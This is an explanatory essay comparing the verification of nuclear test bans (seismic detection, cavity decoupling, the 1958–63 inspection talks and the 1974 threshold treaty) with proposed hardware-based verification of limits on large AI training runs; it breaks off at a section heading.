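# Nuclear test signatures and engineered verification for AI hardware

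## What a signature is and what a treaty needs from it

In arms control, verification means checking whether states keep the limits they have agreed to. For nuclear tests, this checking relies on physical effects. An explosion shakes the ground, sends sound through air and water, and may release radioactive gas, and distant instruments detect these effects whether or not the tester cooperates. More recently, researchers have asked whether states could check limits on artificial intelligence in a comparable way, especially limits on training very large models. A large training run draws a lot of power and gives off heat, but so does any other heavy use of the same data centre. A treaty limiting training would therefore seem to need signals that people deliberately add to the chips or the buildings.

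A signature is a trace that lets an outsider tell that an activity took place. A *natural signature* is a physical trace the activity produces by itself, such as the seismic wave from an underground explosion. An *engineered signature* exists only because somebody added a device, a marking or a record so that others could check.

The verifier is the state or body that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the state or operator being checked. In a treaty between two rivals, each side is both. A verifier can collect some evidence without help, using its own satellites, radar and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the earliest US-Soviet arms agreements authorised only these means, because the Soviets thought that inspectors would spy. Other evidence requires access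 to a declared site, a facility that the inspected party has reported and opened to agreed checks.

Detection means noticing that an event happened, and identification means establishing what kind of event it was. A monitoring system can be good at detection and poor at identification. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and strategy, seismologists in 1963 could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty that states signed that year did not cover underground tests.

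### Training, inference and the size of a run

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights, and inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Both can run on the same hardware, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were first used to draw images and can do many simple calculations at once. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The order was reversed in January 2025.

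Suppose that one GPU sustains roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Twenty thousand GPUs then do 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the same GPUs spent those 116 days answering customers' questions at the same pace, they would do the same number of operations, but a rule about training would not apply to any of that work. A count of operations alone therefore cannot distinguish training from other uses.

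### A reference rule

The article in War on the Rocks offers a concrete rule to test the proposals against. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and the run could go ahead only if the other side had the declaration and monitoring was in place. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and could request access to a site if the evidence looked wrong.

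The rule provides warning but does not cap anything, so both states could keep developing AI, with fewer surprises for each. The article acknowledges that this assumes both governments expect development to continue and neither believes a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expected such a monopoly would have no reason to join. The two-country form is also a simplification, since other states host relevant chips and cloud services.

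Under a complete test ban, a verifier who has identified a nuclear explosion and its location has found a violation. Under the reference rule, a verifier must establish that a computation was training, that it passed the threshold, and that no declaration matches it. Looking up a declaration is easy once the verifier has found the run, but determining what kind of computation it was and how large it was is difficult.

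No government has adopted such a rule, but in 2026 the problem became practical. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to "pace" the frontier. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear weapons policy, responded in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that it was fair to ask how anyone would know whether rival firms and states honoured such an agreement. The same month, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The dialogue is a long way from a training limit. Experts who spoke for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it might produce a way of notifying incidents, but did not expect comprehensive governance. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation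 of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. He and President Xi did agree there that humans should always take part in military decisions, but neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

### The argument in four steps

The comparison between test bans and training limits comes down to this:

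1. A nuclear explosion emits signals that the tester cannot fully suppress.
2. A training run emits no signal that marks it off from permitted computing.
3. A limit on training therefore needs engineered signatures.
4. Engineered signatures can do for a training limit what natural ones do for a test ban. (Or, on the pessimistic view, they cannot.)

The record supports the claim about explosions. Baker found no clear case of a state breaking a test ban. The International Monitoring System, the worldwide sensor network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty has never come into force. The word "fully" matters, though, because a tester can weaken the signals and every network has a detection threshold, the smallest event it reliably picks up. Baker also concedes that the public record would not include a violation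 that was successfully kept secret.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the bluntest version of the claim about training, writing that inspectors at an AI data centre "would find no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations". At a nuclear plant, by contrast, inspectors can measure how far the operator has enriched uranium, and fuel for civilian power needs much less enrichment than a bomb. The claim about data centres is an assertion in a policy report, with no experiment behind it, and taken literally it probably goes too far. Training and inference may load the chips in different rhythms, and engineers can measure whether those rhythms show up in the power draw. The claim is safer if limited to what inspectors could find afterwards, since a GPU that has finished a training run looks like any other GPU, whereas enriched uranium stays enriched.

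A verifier of the reference rule needs to know how much training took place, not how the model behaves. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, AI verification has no signal comparable to the neutron readings that let inspectors tell one Soviet missile from another. That claim is about verifying a model's behaviour, for instance whether it would escalate a conflict, and the same article acknowledges that computing resources leave a measurable footprint.

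The "therefore" in the third step doesn't strictly follow, because verifiers have other sources of information. Baker lists spies, whistleblowers, intercepted communications and the monitoring of trade in suspicious equipment, all of which have played a part in nuclear cases. Such information is often suggestive but inconclusive, and a rival can dismiss a document from a foreign intelligence agency as a fake. Engineered signatures would add routine evidence that both sides have agreed in advance to accept.

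The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives examples of engineered signatures. Operators could retrofit existing hardware with tamper-detecting power meters and with monitors on the links between chips. Future chips could go further and produce attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements by a device about its identity, software or work. The brief cautions that the retrofitted meters could not attest to anything internal to the computation. Designing a signature for verification therefore does not guarantee identification, since even a power meter that nobody has tampered with measures only power.

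### Baker's qualified optimism

It is disputed whether engineered signatures can meet a treaty's needs, and Baker makes the most developed case for optimism. Baker considers only training that relies on thousands of specialised chips, and only checks that use mechanisms inside those chips, such as a tamper-evident log of activity. Baker argues that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. First, states or companies would have to develop ways of checking hardware that are private, secure and acceptably cheap. Second, they would have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps once there is the political will.

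"Managed" here means that states adopted some nuclear verification system despite a similar or greater difficulty, and that the system then worked. On secrecy, Baker observes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be bearable. On cost, back-of-the-envelope estimates put the direct cost of inspections below or about equal to what states already accept for nuclear energy. On law and custom, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The first international safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors.

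These are good reasons to think that governments would tolerate a workable system, but they don't show that engineers can build one. Baker takes the technical side largely from a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, and treats a private, secure method of checking chips as something still to be developed. That condition remains unmet, so the thesis is untested. (Baker did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, and also admits that states may at present accept less costly verification for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.) Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely on hardware checks between rival states. Their estimates for reaching production at scale ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

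### Safeguards and test-ban monitoring

Much of Baker's supporting evidence comes from nuclear safeguards, which are different from test-ban monitoring. Panda and McKeon complain that people writing about AI switch freely between the two.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards. Its inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and in particular that nobody diverts a significant quantity of weapon-usable material. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification. Arms control verification is inter-state, meaning that governments agree on a limit and on a protocol for judging each other's conduct. It can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the test-ban sensor network.

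Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. The record at declared plants is excellent, and Baker knows of no state that even tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The original system did badly at undeclared plants because its designers had not designed it to find secret ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that it missed. Iraq ran a weapons programme in buildings next to its declared ones, and the IAEA learned of it only because Iraq was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War. States then negotiated stronger powers for the agency. A seismic network doesn't depend on declarations, so a tester cannot escape it by leaving a site off a list.

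The reference rule is formally between states, but its routine work would be checking chip inventories and private operators' records and visiting declared data centres. This looks much more like IAEA safeguards than seismic monitoring. The seismic network's success is therefore little evidence of whether the rule would work. The IAEA's experience is a closer guide, and the worrying part of it is undeclared sites.

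### Six questions for every signature

Six questions distinguish a signature that a treaty could rely on from one that is only informative. They apply equally to a seismic wave and to a signed log from a chip.

1. Does the activity emit the signal without anyone's cooperation? If so, a party that leaves the treaty or cheats on it cannot simply switch the signal off.
2. Does the signal identify the activity? Heat from a data centre shows that the chips are busy and leaves open what they are busy with.
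3. Can a verifier read it from afar? States have accepted remote observation more readily than inspectors. In the talks on New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, it was among the first points that the two sides settled.
4. Is it hard to forge? The inspected party owns the building and can get at any meter inside it at any hour.
5. Does it reveal little else? Even bare totals can leak. A long series of them might show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, as the article in War on the Rocks warns.
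6. Does it cover undeclared sites? Someone who meant to break the rule would hardly do it in the building with the meter.

For an engineered signature, the answer to the first question is "no" by definition. This usually makes the answer to the last question "no" as well, because an undeclared site has no monitoring equipment in it. Monitors would receive no signal from a hidden cluster, just as they would if no cluster existed. One way around this is to build the mechanism into the chip at the factory, so that it goes wherever the chip goes. That would still leave out chips made earlier or outside the scheme, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated on-chip methods would take a few years to develop and to put into enough of the world's computing hardware.

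## Detecting underground tests: the talks of 1957 to 1963

The first of these questions is easy to answer for an underground nuclear explosion, because the explosion always shakes the surrounding rock. It is harder to tell from the shaking whether the cause was an explosion. From 1957 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a complete test ban while their scientists were still working out how to distinguish a bomb from an earthquake.

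### How an explosion shakes the ground

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, describes how the rock around the device then turns to gas at about a million degrees and a spherical shock wave travels outward, crushing rock. The shock weakens with distance until it only squeezes the rock, which springs back and settles after a few oscillations. These oscillations travel through the Earth as seismic waves.

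The fastest seismic waves are compressional waves, or P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does to air. Shear waves, or S waves, are slower and shake the rock from side to side. P and S waves both pass through the Earth's deep interior, so seismologists call them body waves. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth and arrive last. At long range, P waves have a frequency of roughly 0.5 to 5 cycles a second, and surface waves complete about one cycle every 20 seconds.

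An explosion pushes about equally on all the walls of its cavity, so it sends out P waves of about the same strength in every direction. A perfectly symmetrical explosion in perfectly even rock would make almost no other waves. Real explosions also make some S waves, partly because the shock releases stress that the rock already held. In an earthquake, two blocks of the Earth's crust slip past each other along a fault. This produces mainly S waves, and the P waves are about a fifth as strong. These P waves also vary with direction. The first P wave squeezes the rock in two of the four quarters around the fault and stretches it in the other two.

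### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that location and depth alone were enough to classify over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes. An event under the ocean floor with no underwater sound is an earthquake. An event more than 15 kilometres down is also an earthquake, because the deepest nuclear tests took place at about 2.5 kilometres and hardly anyone has drilled past 10. To find the depth, seismologists compare arrival times at several stations. They also look for an echo, the part of the wave that travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and arrives after the direct wave. The delay is longer when the source is deeper.

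First motion is the direction in which the ground moves when the first P wave arrives. After an explosion it should move up at every distant station, and after an earthquake it should move down at some of them. One clear downward movement therefore rules out an explosion. Upward movement at every recording station doesn't prove an explosion, because the ground may have moved down where there was no seismometer. Often nobody can read the direction, since P waves tend to grow gradually out of the background noise.

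The most reliable method for shallow events compares body waves with surface waves. Seismologists express the strength of each as a magnitude, called mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. An earthquake ruptures a large area of fault and produces long, slow waves efficiently. An explosion is small and sudden, so more of its signal is at high frequencies. An explosion therefore usually has a lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, cite an explosion in the Aleutian Islands with an Ms of 3.9, where an earthquake of the same mb would have had about 6.1. In Nevada the average gap was smaller, about 0.8. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so a gap of 0.8 means the earthquake's surface waves were about 6.3 times as large (10^0.8). Unlike first motion, this comparison can positively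 identify an explosion.

The negotiators of 1963 could use location, depth and first motion to help tell earthquakes from explosions. Comparing Ms with mb came slightly too late for them to use. In January 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), a group of scientists advising the White House, had noted that surface waves from earthquakes and explosions seemed to differ. It estimated conservatively that surface waves could identify a quarter of the larger suspicious events as earthquakes. The seismologist James Brune and colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in June 1963, about six weeks before the final treaty talks opened in Moscow. Other seismologists published the Aleutian result in 1966 and applied the method to explosions in Algeria in 1967. Methods that compare a signal's strength across many frequencies came later.

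### One explosion and a plan for 170 posts

Rainier, an American test in Nevada on 19 September 1957, was the first underground nuclear explosion to contain all its radioactive products. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, a kiloton being the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The laboratory behind it had waited up to three weeks for safe winds in 1956 and wanted to avoid fallout. But a tester could also suppress nearly all of a bomb's natural signatures by burying it deep enough. In *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, the physicists Brown and Bethe pointed out that a fully contained explosion gives no electromagnetic signal, puts no radioactivity into the air, and makes at most a muffled sound, which leaves only the seismic waves to detect.

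The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the Rainier test could be detected at most 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales consider that recording weak evidence, since it shows many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's, and seismologists have to work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event before they can locate it.

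Rainier was still the only underground nuclear explosion on record when scientists from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 for the Conference of Experts, which had to assess whether states could monitor a test ban. The experts found few problems with monitoring tests in the air or the sea. For underground tests they relied on first motion, and they disagreed about how many monitoring stations, or control posts, were needed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, if five stations had to read the first motion of each. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. The conference recommended this system, which would identify 90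 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

The remaining 10 per cent would need inspection. The experts estimated 20 to 100 such events a year, and *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine put this at two to eight possible treaty violations a month. The experts disagreed on how to decide which events to inspect. The Western side wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

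The Soviet delegation had also said that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Western experts objected that at most stations, switching a few wires could make an upward first motion look like a downward one. A tester who can't stop an explosion from pushing the ground up can still falsify the record, so a verifier needs an instrument it can trust even when the signature is natural.

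### The revised estimates

The agreement on Penney's system lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out another test series, Hardtack II. Only two of its eight underground explosions, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave usable seismic data. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, told US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The data suggested that a test of a given yield made weaker waves than the experts had assumed, and that first motion was harder to read.

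This was bad news for a ban because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. By later counts, about 950 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 5 worldwide and about 7,500 reach magnitude 4. If a five-kiloton test resembles a smaller earthquake, it can be confused with many more natural events. American negotiators told the Soviet side in January 1959 that Penney's system would reach 90 per cent identification only at about 20 kilotons. The US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

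Richards and Zavales put the true number for the Soviet Union and China at approximately zero. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, well over twice the later count. He expected the proposed network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but the 
correct range would have been 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated how strongly a test of a given yield would register. All these errors made a ban look harder to monitor than it was. They would have been difficult for anyone to correct with only two usable explosions.

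Soviet scientists dismissed the data on the formal ground that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismometer. Their better argument concerned the stations' distance from the explosions. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an event, a layer in the Earth's upper mantle spreads out the seismic waves, so stations in this "shadow zone" record weak signals or none. The Americans had included those stations in their averages, which lowered the magnitudes they assigned to Logan and Blanca.

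The dispute led to a research programme. The Panel on Seismic Improvement proposed putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Averaging over many instruments cancels part of the noise, and the panel was reasonably certain this would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer at most stations. It also complained that governments had neglected seismology compared with other sciences. Before 1960, seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel called for about $18 million a year, and Congress provided money on that scale. The programme was called Project Vela. The Defense Department ran its research, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey built its worldwide network of about 125 standard stations.

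By 1962 better earthquake records had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten. In August 1962 the United States expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size in the Soviet Union each year.

Gnome, a three-kiloton nuclear explosion in salt in New Mexico in December 1961, sent out stronger seismic waves than the five-kiloton Logan, and stations in Japan and Sweden detected it. But seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classified it as an earthquake under the depth rule. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that inspectors would have searched the wrong area under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed. The standard calculation ignored regional differences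 in the speed of seismic waves. Analysts can correct for these differences where they know the local rock, but in 1961 nobody in the West had the data to do so for most of the Soviet Union.

### The big hole

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a way to hide a test. His idea relies on the fact that, at low frequencies, the size of the seismic waves is roughly proportional to the volume of new cavity the explosion creates. Testers normally pack the device tightly into a small hole, a practice called tamping. The shock then strains the surrounding rock past its elastic limit, so instead of springing back, the rock flows outward and leaves a large new cavity.

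In a hole that is already large, the same energy spreads over a much bigger wall, so the pressure on it is lower. If the pressure stays below the elastic limit, the wall flexes and returns, and the explosion creates almost no new volume. The explosion is then fully decoupled, and a bigger hole doesn't weaken the low-frequency signal any further. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the minimum radius in salt at 25 metres for one kiloton. For Y kilotons this gives about 25 × Y^(1/3) metres, or 43 metres for a five-kiloton test.

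Latter's group calculated that decoupling could make the signal about 300 times smaller. According to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, the calculation compared the expected signal from a hypothetical 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with the signal measured from the Rainier test in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. The factor therefore combined the effect of the cavity with the difference between salt and tuff. Bethe and Latter presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva later that year. The Soviet side eventually conceded that the theory was valid in principle, but asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it.

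American scientists disagreed about how well a specially designed chamber would conceal an underground test. In March 1959 Berkner, who chaired the seismic panel, reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that such a chamber was the most promising method of concealment, but that his panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely than one near Latter's factor. Project Cowboy then tested the principle with chemical explosives in a salt dome, firing eight shots in two spherical cavities and nine tamped shots for comparison. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded that Cowboy had confirmed the principle and that a factor of 300 was still the best estimate for salt against tuff. Richards and Zavales write that the same experiments pointed to a factor below 300.

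The two accounts may be less far apart than they look. Cowboy had led analysts to believe that a tamped shot in salt gave a signal about 2.5 times smaller than one in tuff. If so, a hole that reduced the signal 300-fold relative to tuff would reduce it only 120-fold relative to salt. (Gnome later suggested that tamped shots in salt were in fact the louder ones.)

The full nuclear test of decoupling came after the treaty. In 1964 the United States exploded Salmon, a tamped device of 5.3 kilotons, in the Tatum salt dome in Mississippi, leaving a roughly spherical cavity about 17 metres in radius. In 1966 it exploded Sterling, a device of 0.38 kilotons, inside that cavity. Allowing for the difference in yield, Sterling's low-frequency signal was about 70 times smaller than a tamped explosion would have produced. A later reanalysis, *Sterling revisited*, corrected an error in the treatment of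 noise and found near-perfect agreement with decoupling theory. At high frequencies the reduction is probably only seven- to tenfold, so a network that records them recovers part of the hidden signal.

A decoupling factor of 70 is well below 300 but still serious. It lowers a test's magnitude by about 1.85, the logarithm of 70. A tamped five-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 4.5, so full decoupling would reduce it to about 2.65. On Soviet land, about 180 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and about 4,000 reach 2.5. Decoupling therefore makes a test harder to detect and also puts it among thousands of earthquakes, at magnitudes where identification methods are weakest.

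The tester's main difficulty is making the cavity. Making one for a one-kiloton test with another explosion, as at Salmon, would take more than 14 kilotons, which would be hard to hide. The alternative, dissolving the salt with water, would take many months for a five-kiloton test and leave enormous amounts of brine to dispose of. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a shot of just 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged decoupling not credible above 10 kilotons, but possible at a few kilotons, particularly if the tester set off a large mining explosion at the same time to mask the test.

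### Three inspections or seven

Since seismology left some events unidentified, the talks turned to how many of them inspectors could visit on Soviet territory each year.

| Date | US offer or demand | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 proposed before | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | None at first, then 2 to 3 |
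| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The last pair of figures comes from War on the Rocks, which attributes both to political judgment about how much uncertainty each government should accept. (In January 1963 the two sides were also stuck at seven and three over the number of sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil.)

A rough calculation shows why experts could not have settled the number of inspections for the negotiators. Suppose there are twelve unidentified events in a year and one is a secret test. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site. With three inspections they miss the test 75 per cent of the time, and with seven about 42 per cent. If three of the twelve events are tests, three inspections miss all of them about 38 per cent of the time, and seven inspections about 5 per cent. Seven inspections are clearly better, but whether three are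 enough depends on how many tests a cheat would need and what risk of exposure would deter them.

The American position also changed less than the evidence did. In 1960 US officials thought that inspecting 30 per cent of unidentified events would deter cheating. By that standard, the 10 to 15 events they expected in 1962 would require three to five inspections, closer to Khrushchev's number than to Kennedy's. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1960 proposal covered only explosions above magnitude 4.75. The United States had since dropped that limit, and a complete ban would also have to deal with smaller and more numerous events.

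Each government had reasons beyond seismology for refusing to compromise. The Soviets feared spying. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and wanted a larger majority. At congressional hearings in March 1963, Romney testified that decoupling could reduce signals by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

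On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, without a moratorium on underground ones. The American negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete ban and dropped it within days. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty, which took effect on 10 October 1963, bans tests in those three environments and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. It has no verification provisions. Each side could monitor the air, space and sea with its own national technical means, but the United States insisted that a ban on underground tests required access to Soviet territory.

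Verification was probably not the only obstacle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only if an extensive programme of underground testing continued, and better seismology would not have removed that demand.

### What later research settled

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Seismologists could identify 90 per cent of events at magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes because the events were deep or far out at sea. They could classify the rest by comparing surface waves with body waves. The network would still have needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia properly. Underground testing was legal, so this record comes from tests that nobody was trying to hide.

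In the three decades after the talks, governments carried out over 1,500 underground nuclear tests, about one a week. These tests supplied much of the evidence, because seismologists could compare their signals with those of earthquakes. The research succeeded because explosions and earthquakes differ physically at the source, and because there were many known examples of each. Recognising AI training by its physical traces would require a similar difference and a similar supply of examples.

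Experts still disagreed about whether hidden tests could be detected. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against extreme attempts at evasion. Six years later the Office of Technology Assessment found no convincing evidence that anyone could confidently identify decoupled explosions below one or two kilotons. It also held that there would always be some yield below which seismologists could not identify tests with confidence. A government deciding whether a complete ban was still worthwhile would then have to weigh the danger of the tests it might miss against the danger of the tests a ban would stop.

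## Measuring the size of a test: the 150-kiloton limit and the joint experiments of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Under such a limit, most explosions are legal, so a verifier has to work out from the seismic signal how big each one was. Seismic stations throughout the world easily detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion, but it is much harder to tell 140 kilotons from 160.

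A limit also gives honest states a reason to test right up to it. Even a precise, unbiased method will overestimate about half of the tests conducted at exactly 150 kilotons, so a single reading above the limit is weak evidence of a violation.

### The treaty of 1974

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that both leaders wanted a quick agreement to show for the summit because a larger deal on strategic weapons was out of reach.

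One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegation left the limit to the two leaders and expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviets had replied, because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons from outside the testing country. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose 150 because it hardly disturbed the US weapons programme.

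The limit took effect in April 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads first. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civil engineering, since a state might otherwise have called a weapon test an excavation. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. Neither side ratified the treaties for more than a decade, but both said they were complying.

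### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They average the explosion's magnitude over many stations, usually from P waves, and then convert the magnitude into a yield with the relation

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and b is the rise in magnitude when the yield goes up tenfold. Both come from past explosions of known yield. The original American relation relied on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

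The constant a depends on the rock deep under the test site. Under Nevada this rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the P waves' energy. Under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the rock is old, cold and solid, and the waves lose less energy. The same explosion therefore registers a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the bias between the sites.

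Published values for Semipalatinsk are a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. For Nevada, a is about 4.05 with the same slope, so the bias is 0.4. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada relation gets a log Y of (6.08 − 4.05) / 0.75, or about 2.71, which corresponds to a yield of about 510 kilotons. The legal test appears to be 3.4 times the limit. This factor, 10^(0.4/0.75), is the same at every yield.

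American officials had encountered this problem almost a decade before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded Longshot, an 80-kiloton device, on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With a slope of 0.75, that error corresponds to a magnitude bias of 0.43.

The remedy is calibration, in which a state reveals the true yield of a test that the other side has recorded, so that the other side can work out *a* for that site. The treaty's original protocol required each side to hand over data on two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he preferred to seek a complete ban. Later, several senators hesitated to approve it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so poor measurements helped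 delay the release of the data that would have improved them. The exchange took place in June 1988.

Until then, outsiders had to infer the bias from other evidence. A 1987 article in Physics Today compared the pattern of Soviet tests with that of American tests under several assumed values of the bias, taking into account the laws of physics and what each military would need to test.

### The charges of cheating

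When the limit took effect, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

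With the figures above, correcting for only 0.2 of a bias of 0.4 would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 277 kilotons. The panel was cautious because too large a correction would make real violations look legal. But the smaller correction made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, charges that van der Vink and Paine attribute to the half-sized correction.

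The estimates also had random error. Officials described seismic methods as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Defense Department witness presented this to Congress as a 95 per cent probability that a test measured at 150 kilotons had an actual yield "as high as 300 kilotons" or as low as 75. That greatly exaggerated the opportunity for cheating. A 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and a country that cheats cannot control whether the error makes its test look smaller or larger.

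Smaller violations are also risky if a state repeats them. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21 per cent chance of being measured below 150, and the chance that five such tests would all be measured below 150 is less than one in 2,000. One high reading would not prove a violation, but a series of readings centred on 200 would look different from a series centred on 150. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned similarly that the United States would notice sustained testing above the limit, and that a single undetected test would be worth little. This reasoning works only for random error, because a wrong value for the bias shifts every estimate in the same direction and more tests don't average it out.

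The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The office judged both records consistent with compliance. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency nevertheless repeated the charge that the Soviet Union had likely violated the limit. Asked why, he said the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which was a reason to want better measurements but not evidence of cheating.

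### A cable beside the bomb

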